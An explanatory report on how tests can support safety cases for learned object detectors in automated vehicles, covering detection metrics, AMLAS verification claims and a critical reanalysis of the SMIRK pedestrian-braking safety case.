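# Test evidence for the safety of learned object detectors, and how to show that the tests and the test platform are adequate

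## The safety requirement, the detector and the argument from tests

An object detector is a program that takes an image and returns boxes around the objects in it, each with a class such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign". Automated cars use detectors to find signs and road users in camera images, and engineers are developing detectors to find obstacles on railway tracks and to locate runways as aircraft approach them. Nearly all current detectors are learned. Developers collect a large set of images on which people have drawn the correct boxes, and a training procedure adjusts a neural network until its boxes resemble those, without anyone writing rules for telling a stop sign from a red advertising board.

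Without written rules, it is hard to show that the finished detector is safe. Assessors of conventional software can trace the code back to a detailed specification. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out that in machine learning, representative data sets replace this specification. The range of inputs is also vast. A single high-definition video frame holds more than six million values, and nobody can list every scene that a camera on a public road will record. Mathematical methods can prove some narrow properties of a network, but they do not yet scale to many of the networks in industrial use. The argument that a detector is safe therefore relies largely on tests.

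Good test results support a claim of safety only if several other conditions hold. The score has to measure what the vehicle needs from the detector. The test images have to represent the roads, weather and light in which the vehicle will drive, which are called its operational design domain (ODD). The test platform (the camera or simulator, the computer and the software used in the test) has to behave like the operational platform (the equipment in the vehicle).

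### How testers score a detector

A detection consists of a box, a class label and a confidence score, usually a number between 0 and 1, which other software can use to rank the detections. Conceptually, the detector first places boxes around objects and then assigns a class to each box. Paterson and colleagues describe what an error at either step could cause on the road. If the detector misses a stop sign, the vehicle may enter a junction at speed. If it mistakes a 30 mph sign for a 60 mph sign, the vehicle may drive much too fast. If it puts a sign in the wrong place, the vehicle may stop on the main carriageway of a motorway for a sign meant only for drivers who are leaving it.

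Testers judge a detector's box by comparing it with the true box, which a person has drawn. The overlap score, or intersection over union (IoU), is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the true box measures 40 by 40 pixels and the detector returns a box of the same size, 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 40 = 1,200 pixels and together cover 1,600 + 1,600 − 1,200 = 2,000, which gives an overlap score of 0.6. Most testers accept a box at 0.5 or above, so this one would count as correct. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of vision-based aircraft landing, sets the limit at 0.7 because the use is safety-critical, and the same box would fail under that limit.

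A box with the right class and enough overlap is a correct detection, and any other box is a false detection. An object without a correct box is a miss, so a badly placed box counts against the detector twice. Two ratios follow, which *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021) defines in the usual way:

- precision = correct detections ÷ all detections
- recall = correct detections ÷ all real objects

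Precision and recall both depend on how many low-confidence boxes the tester keeps. For example, a detector might return six boxes on a test set with five stop signs. The table lists the boxes from highest to lowest confidence, and each row gives the precision and recall for that box and all those above it.

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.20 |
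| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | no | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | yes | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.45 | yes | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.30 | no | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Average precision (AP) condenses such a table into one number, the area under the curve of precision against recall. In the simplest calculation, the tester takes the precision at each row where the detector finds a sign, enters zero for each sign it never finds, and averages over all the signs: (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.80 + 0) ÷ 5 = 0.71. Tools that first smooth the curve give 0.72. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes, so with a single class it equals AP. Both depend on the overlap limit, and an mAP figure is incomplete without it. Researchers report mAP either at a limit of 0.50 or, more strictly, averaged over limits from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, as *Cognitive-YOLO* (2025) sets out.

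In service, a detector needs one confidence threshold, and the software keeps only the boxes that score above it. With a threshold of 0.5 the detector in the table finds three of the five signs, and with 0.4 it finds four. Its AP is 0.71 either way, because AP depends only on the ranking of the boxes and requires no threshold, as *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rip currents, states. Developers commonly choose the threshold that maximises the F1 score, which weighs a miss and a false detection equally. For a braking system, the two errors will rarely be equally harmful. The threshold matters most when conditions change. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an experiment by Oksuz and colleagues in which a detector was trained on one set of driving images and tested on images from another. At its chosen threshold, it erred mostly by missing objects.

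### Safety cases and their notation

Standards and regulations for nuclear power, medical devices and air traffic control require a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition, in which a safety case consists of an organised argument and the evidence behind it. Together they must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the safety of the system in a stated use and environment. Without the argument, readers would have to guess which claim each test report supports and what else must be true for that claim to hold.

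Many safety engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A *goal* is a claim, for example that a detector satisfies a requirement. A *strategy* explains how the author breaks a claim down into smaller ones. *Context* states the conditions under which a claim holds, such as the vehicle, the roads or the data set. *Assumptions* record what the author takes for granted, and *justifications* explain why a step is reasonable. The breakdown ends in *solutions*, which are references to evidence. The author marks any claim that still lacks support as undeveloped.

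Much of this structure recurs from one system to the next, so safety engineers publish argument patterns, which are templates with blanks in curly brackets for the details of a particular system. Patterns save effort and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous.

The argument pattern that concerns tests of learned detectors comes from the University of York. An early version appears in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, 2020). Its main claim is that the model satisfies its safety requirements in the defined operating context. The user must attach a separate argument for confidence at six points: the operating environment, the requirements, the model, the development data, the test data and the verification results. There is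 no separate point for the test platform. The paper also calls for an assurance team to gather its own data, look for difficult and rare cases, and withhold these data from the developers until the model is final.

Hawkins and colleagues turned this into AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method with six stages: scope, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage has its own argument pattern, and the verification pattern includes a claim about the test platform. The 2025 paper by Paterson and colleagues presents the method again with revised diagrams and a running example about stop signs.

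### The stop-sign example

The example starts with a requirement on the vehicle, which must recognise a stop sign in time to halt safely. Paterson and colleagues suggest setting a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing this by the number of stop signs on 1,000 miles of road gives a tolerable probability of missing any one sign. The camera records each sign in many frames, so the software that makes the driving decisions has several chances to notice it. The frame rate and the logic of that software determine how many frames the detector has to succeed in. The distance at which it must detect the sign depends on the vehicle's top speed and its braking performance on a bad road.

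Paterson and colleagues describe these steps but do not work through the numbers, so their values are illustrative. They set three requirements for the detector as a vehicle component (SR1 to SR3) and derive two more for the learned model (MLR1 and MLR2).

| Label | Requirement |
|---|---|
| SR1 | The detector correctly detects any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames where a sign exists within 80 metres. |
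| SR2 | The probability that it reports a stop sign on the planned route where none exists is below 1% in each frame. |
| SR3 | It detects stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. |
| MLR1 | Its mean average precision for stop signs is at least 0.90. |
| MLR2 | It satisfies MLR1 across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage. |

The ranges in MLR2 are coarse. Rain and fog each have four levels from none to high, and glare has four settings. Ambient light, damage and obscuration (none, 10% and 50%) each have three. That makes 1,728 combinations, although some will not occur on a real road.

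SR1 and SR2 make sense only in combination with the software that uses the detector's output. At 30 frames a second, a false-detection rate just under 1% would produce almost 18 false stop-sign detections a minute, which is tolerable only if that software ignores isolated detections. SR1 is also ambiguous, because it may require success in 95% of the frames of each sign or in 95% of all frames combined. Under the second reading, a detector that misses one sign in twenty in every frame could pass.

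The step from SR1–SR3 to MLR1 is harder to defend. Paterson and colleagues argue that mAP combines recall, precision and accuracy of location, and so covers all three component requirements in one figure. They do not state an overlap limit for it. More importantly, overlap in the image is a poor measure of distance in metres. A predicted box can be a full sign's width to one side of a 75-centimetre stop sign and score zero for overlap, yet still be within the 1.2 metres of SR3. A box can also have a high overlap score but a large error in depth. If the vehicle judges distance by the apparent size of the sign, a box that is 10% too small in both directions has an overlap score of 0.81 but puts a sign at 80 metres almost 9 metres too far away.

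Paterson and colleagues recognise that the threshold needs justification. They propose to calculate distances from the development images and show that an overlap score that violates MLR1 also violates SR3. For safety, they need to show the converse, that every position error violating SR3 also violates MLR1. They advise more generally that a single value rarely defines safe performance, and they list the choice of precise metrics among the open questions.

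### The pedestrian-crossing example

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) had earlier addressed a similar problem with a trained detector and a real data set. Its automated car drives in British towns, in daylight and variable weather, and has to stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is using it. When the car is 50 metres away, the detector has to identify the pedestrians on the crossing or within a metre of it. It may miss each pedestrian in at most 1 frame in 5, and it has to place them within 50 centimetres of their true position. The limit on misses avoids the ambiguity of SR1 because it applies to each pedestrian in a sequence of images.

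The 50-metre distance is based on a speed of 60 km/h and comfortable braking of about 20 km/h per second on a damp road. Steady braking at that rate takes 25 metres. That leaves another 25 metres, or 1.5 seconds of travel at 60 km/h, though Gauerhof and colleagues do not present it as a margin.

They trained their detector on JAAD, a public collection of videos of pedestrians filmed in North America and Eastern Europe, and then went through their requirements one at a time. The data set fell short of many requirements, and they could not check others. For example, they could not check the limit of 1 frame in 5 because they lacked the software to follow a pedestrian's detections from frame to frame. They had expected a public data set to be insufficient, and the exercise is valuable because it shows precisely where the data set falls short.

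### The verification argument, claim by claim

The argument from tests at the verification stage of AMLAS has the following form. The wording is shortened, and the numbering follows Paterson and colleagues.

- **G5.1** The model satisfies the safety requirement.
  - **G5.2** Verification of the model is independent of its development.
  - **G5.3** The model satisfies the requirement on the test data.
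    - **G5.5** The test results show that the model satisfies the requirement.
    - **G5.9** The test data are sufficient to verify the intent of the requirement in the operating context.
    - **G5.6** The test platform is sufficiently representative of the operational platform.

The missing numbers belong to a parallel branch for formal verification. A strategy between G5.1 and G5.3 explains the choice of tests, proofs or both. The user completes the argument for every safety requirement. A detector can produce excellent results even if one of these claims, or the top-level requirement, is unsound.

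**The requirement (G5.1).** Suppose a test set contains 1,000 frames with one stop sign each, all within 80 metres. A detector finds 920 of the signs with well-placed boxes, misses the other 80, and makes no false detections. Its precision is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.92, so its average precision is 0.92 and it passes MLR1. But it fails SR1, because it succeeds in 92% of frames and the vehicle needs 95%. Every step of the argument for G5.1 would be correct, yet the detector would not be good enough for the vehicle. AMLAS addresses this danger at the requirements stage with a separate claim that the model's requirements are a valid development of the component's requirements. To support that claim, experts can review how the model's requirements were derived, or engineers can simulate a system that meets them and check whether it behaves safely.

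**Independence (G5.2).** Developers usually train many candidate models and keep the best. If 100 candidates would each find 94% of stop signs in the long run, and their errors were independent, chance alone would lift the best score on a test of 1,000 signs to about 96%. The developers could then report success against a 95% requirement that none of the models meets. Real candidates share many of their errors, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Testing the chosen model on fresh data that nobody had used to choose it would reveal the shortfall. Hawkins and colleagues also warn that developers who can see the verification data tend to find techniques that get round particular samples without fixing the general weakness. They ask for a log of the measures that kept the data away from the development team. The separation should increase with the stakes, from separate data sets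 to separate engineers or organisations.

**Performance on the test data (G5.3).** An average over all the data may hide failure on the objects that the requirement concerns. Gauerhof and colleagues measured a log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over a range of permitted false detections per image. It was 29.03% for all pedestrians taller than 50 pixels, 46.78% for unobscured pedestrians between 50 and 75 pixels tall, and 7.96% for unobscured pedestrians between 100 and 200 pixels tall. Pedestrians look smaller when they are farther away, and the requirement is about pedestrians 50 metres away. A data set with more people close to the car would have improved the overall figure without making the detector better at that distance. Hawkins and colleagues therefore expect the tests of each requirement to use the relevant subset of the verification data.

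**The results (G5.5).** The test results depend on the accuracy of the true boxes. Gauerhof and colleagues give the example of a labeller whose box leaves out a pedestrian's arm or leg. A detector that makes the same error then scores well, even though its box breaches the 50-centimetre limit when measured against the whole person. Boxes that are too large would mark free road as occupied. The requirements therefore state that a box must contain the entire pedestrian and may exceed the smallest such box by no more than 10% in any dimension. For JAAD, Gauerhof and colleagues identified the labelling tool but found no description of how the boxes were checked.

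**The test data (G5.9).** Most pedestrians in the JAAD images are very close to the car, so even a perfect score on them would be weak evidence of performance at 50 metres. The images also include no fog, which is part of the ODD, no running pedestrians, and no pelican crossings, a common British type with signals that pedestrians operate. The images in the stop-sign example have a similar weakness because they come from Germany. Paterson and colleagues propose to remove those with signs that do not apply in Britain, but the remaining images would still show traffic keeping to the right, while British traffic keeps to the left.

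To make their verification data hard as well as relevant, they add images at the extremes of each range in MLR2 and combinations that trouble human drivers, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. Where no real images are available, they alter existing ones. Unlike development data, the verification set need not be balanced or complete. This is sensible for finding faults, but SR1 refers to frames in service, and a score on a set that deliberately over-represents bad conditions does not estimate the detector's success rate on those frames. A score of 97% would be encouraging, while 93% would leave open whether the detector reaches 95% on ordinary roads.

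The claim about the test platform (G5.6) has the least support. Hawkins and colleagues explain that it matters particularly when the tests do not run on the target system. They call for evidence that the test platform and environment are sufficiently representative, but do not develop the claim further. Four years later, the corresponding diagram by Paterson and colleagues shows no evidence beneath the claim. Their stop-sign example goes into some detail about extra images and fog, but gives no evidence about the test platform either.

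The example's data stage contains the closest thing to such evidence. One data requirement is that all images be sufficiently representative of those from the vehicle's own camera, but the images come from a different camera. Paterson and colleagues address this difference in one sentence, which asserts that the cameras have comparable performance characteristics and that the images have identical resolution. They cite no measurement and do not name the characteristics.

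Gauerhof and colleagues had treated the same point just as briefly. They explain well why cameras matter, noting that two lenses may differ in distortion, in how much they darken the edges of an image and in the colour fringes they produce. Yet they accept the consumer cameras used to record JAAD as a match for the stereo camera on their vehicle because the resolutions are compatible.

Resolution alone cannot support that conclusion, because a person's size in the image also depends on the camera's field of view. If two cameras both produce images 1,280 pixels wide, but one has a horizontal field of view of 50 degrees and the other 100 degrees, a person 1.7 metres tall standing 50 metres away is about 47 pixels tall in the narrower view and about 18 in the wider one. The detector's task is quite different in the two images, although their resolution is the same. Both heights are also below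 the 50-pixel minimum at which Gauerhof and colleagues counted pedestrians.

AMLAS returns to part of the problem at the deployment stage, which covers differences between the hardware and software used in development and those in the vehicle. In the stop-sign example, the vehicle's computer requires a lighter software library, TensorFlow Lite, which stores the network's weights at lower precision. Paterson and colleagues accept that this may reduce performance and prescribe rerunning the verification activities on the deployment hardware, but they give no results for this. A rerun with the same stored images would test the computer and the software but not the difference between the cameras. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system. Its verification claims are numbered somewhat differently (G5.4 for results, G5.5 for data, G5.6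 for the platform), and here the platform claim is supported by a reference to evidence, the project's verification log.

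## A published safety case worked through: the SMIRK pedestrian braking system

SMIRK is an experimental system that brakes a car when it is about to hit a pedestrian. Researchers from the Swedish institute RISE, Lund University and several engineering firms built it to take one learned detector through all six stages of AMLAS and publish the complete safety case. They believe they were the first to apply the whole method without its inventors' help. In *SMIRK*, Socha, Borg and Henriksson (2022) summarise the software and note that the training data are public. The full account, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, lists correct detections, misses and false detections in enough detail for readers to recalculate the results.

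The team concluded that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but their own counts contradict this. The pedestrian detector alone made too many false detections. Adding an anomaly detector removed nearly all of them but caused so many extra misses that the combined system failed a requirement the pedestrian detector had met on its own.

### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK runs only in ESI Pro-SiVIC, a commercial driving simulator, and the project's web page, RISE's *SMIRK*, carries a warning never to use it in a real vehicle. A simulated radar tracks objects ahead of the car, and SMIRK calculates the time to collision, assuming the car and the object keep their speed and direction. When that time falls below four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to the detector, a small version of the YOLOv5 network with about 7.5 million parameters. The team trained the detector from scratch to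 detect only pedestrians.

If the detector finds a pedestrian, the anomaly detector checks whether the object in the bounding box resembles the training images. A few hand-written rules then reject implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. SMIRK applies full braking power if the detection passes these checks.

The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a small fraction of its size and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar images more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests an unfamiliar object. The team first gave it the whole camera image, but a single unfamiliar object hardly changed the result because most of the image was familiar background. They then gave it only the contents of the object detector's box, stretched to the average proportions of a pedestrian. This worked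 better but was still unreliable at close range, where the team had few training images, so the check applies only to objects at least 10 metres away.

Once the anomaly detector has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the encounter. This prevents SMIRK from braking for a rejected cone within 10 metres, where the anomaly check no longer applies. However, a single wrong rejection can also prevent it from braking for a pedestrian.

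The operational design domain is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on single-lane country roads with clear markings, through open fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stays still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

### Two hazards and six performance requirements

SMIRK can fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it can brake for something else, which the team calls ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but one the driver can control by braking. Ghost braking can be fatal too, and the driver can do almost nothing about it. This helps explain why the requirements allow far fewer false detections than misses. The team adapted most of the requirements from the pedestrian-crossing example of Gauerhof and colleagues and from AMLAS. The labels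 below are shortened.

| Label | Requirement for objects less than four seconds from collision |
|---|---|
| R1 | Identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%. |
| R2 | Miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. |
| R3 | Make false detections in no more than 0.1% of images within 80 metres. |
| R4 | In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, miss no pedestrian within 80 metres more than once. |
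| R5 | Locate pedestrians within 80 metres to within 50 centimetres. |
| R6 | Process at least 10 images a second in the simulator. |

The detector must also meet four robustness requirements. It must perform as required throughout the operational design domain, and it must identify pedestrians of any size or appearance in any upright pose.

The 80-metre limit fits a pedestrian who is standing still, because a car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds. If the pedestrian runs towards the car at 15 km/h, the two are 94 metres apart when the radar triggers the detector. The performance requirements therefore don't cover the first 14 metres of the approach, which last about 0.6 seconds.

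### Three data sets and a separate test team

The team recorded all the images in the simulator. In each run the car stood still while a human figure or a plain geometric shape moved in front of it. They repeated the same 616 runs for each of eight human figures. The runs differed in the figure's speed, direction, starting distance and position relative to the road. Each of five shapes crossed the road in 20 runs.

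The images look very similar within one such run and from one run to the next. A random split would therefore have filled the test set with near copies of the training images. The team avoided this by giving each data set its own figures and shapes.

| Data set | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | man in casual clothes, woman in business-casual clothes, man in business clothes | cylinder |
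| Internal test | woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | sphere, cone |
| Verification | woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | cube, pyramid |

The confidence threshold shows why this separation matters. The team set it at 0.448 to keep false detections below 0.1% on development data held back from training. The only shape in those images was the cylinder, which also appeared in the training data. The false detection rate rose to 0.42% on the internal test data, which contained spheres and cones, and to 0.21% on the verification data, which contained cubes and pyramids.

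The firm Semcon led the development of the model, with support from RISE. Engineers from another firm, Infotiv, led the verification and took no part in the development. This is good evidence for the AMLAS claim that verification is independent of development. The separation was weaker in the tests of the whole system, where three authors from RISE and Semcon decided at a meeting that two of the requirement-based tests had passed.

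### Results on the verification data

The verification set contains 208,884 images from 1,888 runs, and consecutive images in a run are far from independent. The table gives the results within 80 metres, with recall recalculated from the counts.

| | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 158,066 | 158,066 |
| Pedestrians found | 151,976 | 149,214 |
| Pedestrians missed | 210 | 2,972 |
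| False detections | 330 | 23 |
| Recall | 99.86% | 98.05% |
| False detections per image (R3) | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences with two or more misses (R4) | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone made twice as many false detections as R3 allows. Adding the anomaly detector brought the rate well below the limit, but caused nine extra misses for every false detection it removed. The team's hazard ratings partly justify this trade-off, since the driver can still brake for a pedestrian whom SMIRK has missed. But that relies on an attentive driver, and SMIRK must still meet R4.

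R4 allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the combined system had them in 2.3%. The team recorded a pass because they compared the result with a limit of 3%, and they gave no reason for using a different limit. Under the requirements as written, the detector alone fails R3 and the combined system fails R4.

The extra misses also came close together. The anomaly detector added 2,762 misses and 3,298 failing sequences, and an isolated miss does not make any sequence fail. A braking system can recover from one missed image a tenth of a second later. A long run of misses is much more dangerous, and the rule that a rejected object stays rejected could cause one.

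SMIRK met the other four performance requirements. The system tests covered R6, and the complete verification set covered the other three. The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, against a limit of 50. The slowest image took 51.6 milliseconds to process, and R6 allows 100.

For R1, the team reported 96.1% for the detector alone and 94.4% for the combined system. Both figures are lower than recall because the team divided the number of pedestrians found by the total number of images, including 5,880 with no pedestrian. A perfect detector would have scored only 96.3% by this method. If more than 7% of the images had contained no pedestrian, even a perfect detector would have failed the 93% requirement.

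Two entries in the published results are also wrong, although neither affects a verdict. The combined system's recall within 80 metres is listed as 99.05%, but the counts give 98.05%. Within 50 metres, one table lists 2,972 misses and another lists 2,927. Only 2,927 gives the same total number of pedestrians as the counts for the detector alone, and it puts recall at 96.6%.

### What counts as a false detection

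The false-detection rate of 0.21% looks small mainly because the test set contains few objects that could cause a false detection. According to the counts for each slice of the data, only 708 of the 158,066 images within 80 metres come from runs with a cube or pyramid. These 708 images produced 306 of the 330 false detections, so the detector mistook the shape for a pedestrian in 43% of them. Even if it had done so in all 708, the overall rate would have been below 0.5%.

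The 43% figure is more relevant to ghost braking, because SMIRK consults the detector only after the radar has found something on a collision course, to determine whether it is a person. The anomaly detector did very well by this measure, rejecting the shape in all 306 cases. However, the evidence covers only two plain shapes, which always crossed the road at least 10 metres from the car, where the anomaly check applies.

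The remaining 24 false detections within 80 metres were boxes around actual pedestrians that overlapped too little with the true box. The team reports that pyramids and children caused roughly equal shares of the 330 false detections, but this is true only of the 990 false detections at all distances, of which the shapes caused 456 and the child 512.

A badly placed box around a pedestrian does not lead to ghost braking, because braking is the right response. In one example in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, the detector found the person, but the overlap score was only 0.3. The simulator had drawn the true box around every visible part of the figure, and the box was much larger as a result, probably because of a single pixel below an arm. A simulator's labels can therefore be exact but still poorly suited to scoring a detector. The team found that newcomers struggled with the idea that a detected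 pedestrian could count as a false detection, and they recommend training project staff in how the scores work.

### The pedestrians SMIRK missed

The team also scored slices of the verification data, such as running pedestrians, children and men. They report occluded pedestrians as a weak slice, with a recall of 84.0% for the detector alone and 78.1% with the anomaly detector. Nothing in SMIRK's simulated world can block the view of a pedestrian, so "occluded" here means that the edge of the image cuts off part of the figure. The slice contains 1,031 such images. The detector missed the pedestrian in 165 of them, and these account for all its misses within 50 metres.

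Children were hard to detect mainly at long range, where they occupy few pixels. Beyond 80 metres, the combined system found the child in 76% of the images, and the detector produced 507 badly fitting boxes. Within 80 metres, recall was 99.4%. The team treated the distant images as outside the operational design domain, but a child running towards a fast car can be within four seconds of a collision while still more than 80 metres away. The likely harm is a short delay in braking, since detection improves sharply at shorter distances.

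The most serious weakness is in the slice labelled "males", which contains only the construction worker, the one man in the verification data. On its own, the object detector recognised him better than either of the other two figures, missing him in only 54 of 67,609 appearances. Adding the anomaly detector raised his misses to 2,600. He accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses, all of them within 50 metres. His clothes may have differed too much from those of the three figures in the development data, though the team do not examine the cause.

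These misses are enough to break R2 for the worker. The three figures went through identical runs, so each should account for about a third of the images within 50 metres. On that assumption, the combined system missed the worker in 8% to 9% of his images at that distance, above R2's limit of 7%. The average over all three figures was only 3.4%. The team calculated separate results for children, whom they called the most troublesome slice, and showed that these were within the limits. They did not do this for the worker, although appearance should not matter under the robustness requirements and road workers spend more time on the road than most people.

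This problem had not shown up in the internal test data, where the anomaly detector added just 20 misses within 80 metres and seemed to do almost no harm. It appeared with the new figures in the verification set, which is a strong argument for separating data by figure. However, the simulator's catalogue has only one construction worker, so these tests can't show how many other kinds of clothing would have the same effect.

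### Tests of the complete braking system

For the system tests, the team connected the detector to the radar, the rules and the simulated brakes, and let the car drive. They varied the pedestrian's starting side, distance, appearance, speed and direction, as well as the car's speed. A software tool selected 25 of the 2,430 possible combinations, intended to include every pair of values at least once. Twenty-five scenarios cannot cover every pair, because the six appearances and five directions alone make 30 pairs.

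SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios, each time as soon as the radar reported less than four seconds to collision. It avoided hitting the pedestrian in 23. The two collisions still counted as passes because the test only required SMIRK to start emergency braking. In one collision, the pedestrian started 15 metres from the car, and braking reduced the speed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before impact.

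The other collision deserved more investigation. A woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away while it approached at 16 metres per second, and the car hit her at 15.99 metres per second. The collision may have been unavoidable, but full braking during the second or so before impact should have reduced the car's speed by much more than 0.01 metres per second. The brakes must have taken effect only just before the impact. The team recorded a delay of zero, but they measured it from the radar's first report to the start of braking, so a late report would not have increased it.

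The range of speeds is another weakness. SMIRK is meant for country roads with speeds up to 70 km/h, yet the car started at less than 22 km/h in 13 of the 25 scenarios. In about half of the scenarios, the reported speed is outside the range assigned in the test plan. The construction worker appears in four scenarios, and SMIRK braked for him each time, but four runs can easily miss a fault that affects fewer than one in ten of his images at close range.

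The team ran 13 further scenarios, chosen from 324 combinations, with spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids. SMIRK did not brake in any of them. The plan included objects that start on the road and objects that stand still, but all 13 selected objects start beside the road and move across it, so the tests leave out the familiar case of something lying in the lane. The team also repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in every numerical value, and report that SMIRK passed these too.

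### The platform claim inside a single simulator

In Appendix A, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* cites only the team's verification log as evidence for the AMLAS claim about the test platform. The log describes the independent test team, the slices and the scoring rule, but does not compare platforms.

The team trained and tested SMIRK in the same simulator in which they intend to operate it, so the test platform closely matches the operating environment. The simulated camera has the same resolution, position and field of view throughout. The one remaining difference is that the car stands still in all the recorded images but moves in operation. The team did not measure whether this affects the detector, and only the system tests include a moving car.

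The claim is therefore easy to accept for SMIRK as the team defined it, but it provides no evidence about real roads. It also gives other developers no example to follow when their test platform differs from the vehicle, as it usually does. Even within the simulator, the safety case does not cover the whole platform. RISE assumes that the surrounding development process complies with ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, and offers no assurance for external tools.

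The team acknowledge that the simulated scenes contain only scripted objects, and so lack the dustbins, shrubs and animals that a detector on a real road would have to tell apart from people. They tried to compensate by adding images of cylinders to the development data, and found that the detector needed these to distinguish pedestrians from basic shapes. They consider it an open question how to specify such negative examples for simulated data.

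The radar is simplified even more than the scenery. All pedestrians, including the child, have the same radar signature, and all the shapes share another, based on a simple sphere. The team acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the system test results. This matters because SMIRK runs the detector only after the radar has reported an object, so the detector never processes a pedestrian whom the radar misses.

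The industrial partners were concerned about liability and so reluctant to have their names connected with the safety of the system that the team removed most of the information about who had contributed what. The team accept that this threatens the validity of their work. It also makes it harder for an outsider to check whether the testers were independent. The team expect that the requirements would carry over to a system for real vehicles, but that the data and deployment stages of the safety case would have to change the most.

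## Image-by-image scores compared with the behaviour of the whole system

Developers can score a detector on hundreds of thousands of images but can run far fewer driving tests, so it matters how closely the scores match the vehicle's behaviour. SMIRK failed a requirement on sequences of five images but still braked in all 25 of its driving scenarios. A vehicle can also fail driving tests even though its detector has good image scores, which is more dangerous.

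### Two detectors with the same mAP

In the stop-sign example of Paterson and colleagues, the vehicle needs a detector that finds a sign in 95% of frames and reports a non-existent sign in fewer than 1%. The learned model must reach a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. But average precision summarises performance across many confidence thresholds, while the vehicle uses only one, and two detectors with the same average precision can differ greatly at that threshold.

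Suppose a test set contains 1,000 frames with one stop sign each and 1,000 frames without any. Detector A finds 960 of the signs and makes no false detections. Detector B's detections, ranked from most to least confident, are 900 signs, then 50 false detections, each in a different frame without a sign, then 65 more signs. Both detectors have an average precision of 0.96.

| | A | B, high threshold | B, low threshold |
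|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Signs found (at least 95% needed) | 96% | 90% | 96.5% |
| Empty frames with a false detection (under 1% needed) | 0% | 0% | 5% |

No threshold makes B acceptable. If the threshold is high enough to exclude the false detections, B misses one sign in ten. If it is low enough to detect the last 65 signs, B also reports a stop sign in one empty frame in twenty. Average precision hardly changes, because the 50 false detections lower precision only at the 65 signs ranked below them.

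The score also depends on how many empty frames the tester includes. Suppose a detector finds 95% of signs and makes a false detection in 0.9% of empty frames, which meets both of the vehicle's requirements. In a test with 1,000 sign frames and 1,000 empty frames, it makes 9 false detections, and its precision at that threshold is 99%. If the tester raises the number of empty frames to 99,000, which is closer to ordinary driving, it makes 891 false detections, and its precision drops to 52%. If the detector is confident about many of them, its mAP could fall below 0.90. A tester who sets a minimum mAP can therefore reject a detector that meets the vehicle's requirements, as well as accept one that doesn't.

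Developers can avoid both problems by requiring a minimum recall and a maximum false-detection rate at the threshold used in service. mAP is still useful earlier, when they are comparing candidate models and have not yet chosen a threshold.

### Mistakes in the labels

These calculations assume that every label is correct. Suppose a test set has 10,000 frames with a stop sign, and a detector finds 9,450 of the signs. Its true recall is 94.5%, which is too low to pass. If the labellers overlooked 100 faint or distant signs (1% of the total), and the detector missed the same 100, those frames count as empty. The measured recall is then 9,450 ÷ 9,900, or 95.5%, and the detector passes. If it had found those 100 signs, the tester would have counted them as false detections.

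Errors in the labelled box matter most for distant objects. In an image 1,280 pixels wide with a 50-degree field of view, a 75-centimetre sign 80 metres away is about 13 pixels across. If the labeller draws the box one pixel too large on every side, a perfectly placed detection gets an overlap score of 13² ÷ 15², or 0.75. The detection passes at the usual limit of 0.5 but fails at the four strictest of the ten limits between 0.50 and 0.95. If every label in a test set produced this overlap, a perfect detector would have an mAP of 0.60 averaged over those limits.

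Paterson and colleagues ask developers to define acceptable limits on variation in labelling, and recognise that this is difficult where labellers must use judgement. To justify a claim of 95% recall, the developers also need to measure how often their labels are wrong. A second team could relabel a random sample of the test images, but people who look at the same image tend to miss the same faint signs. A survey of where the signs stand would reveal these omissions.

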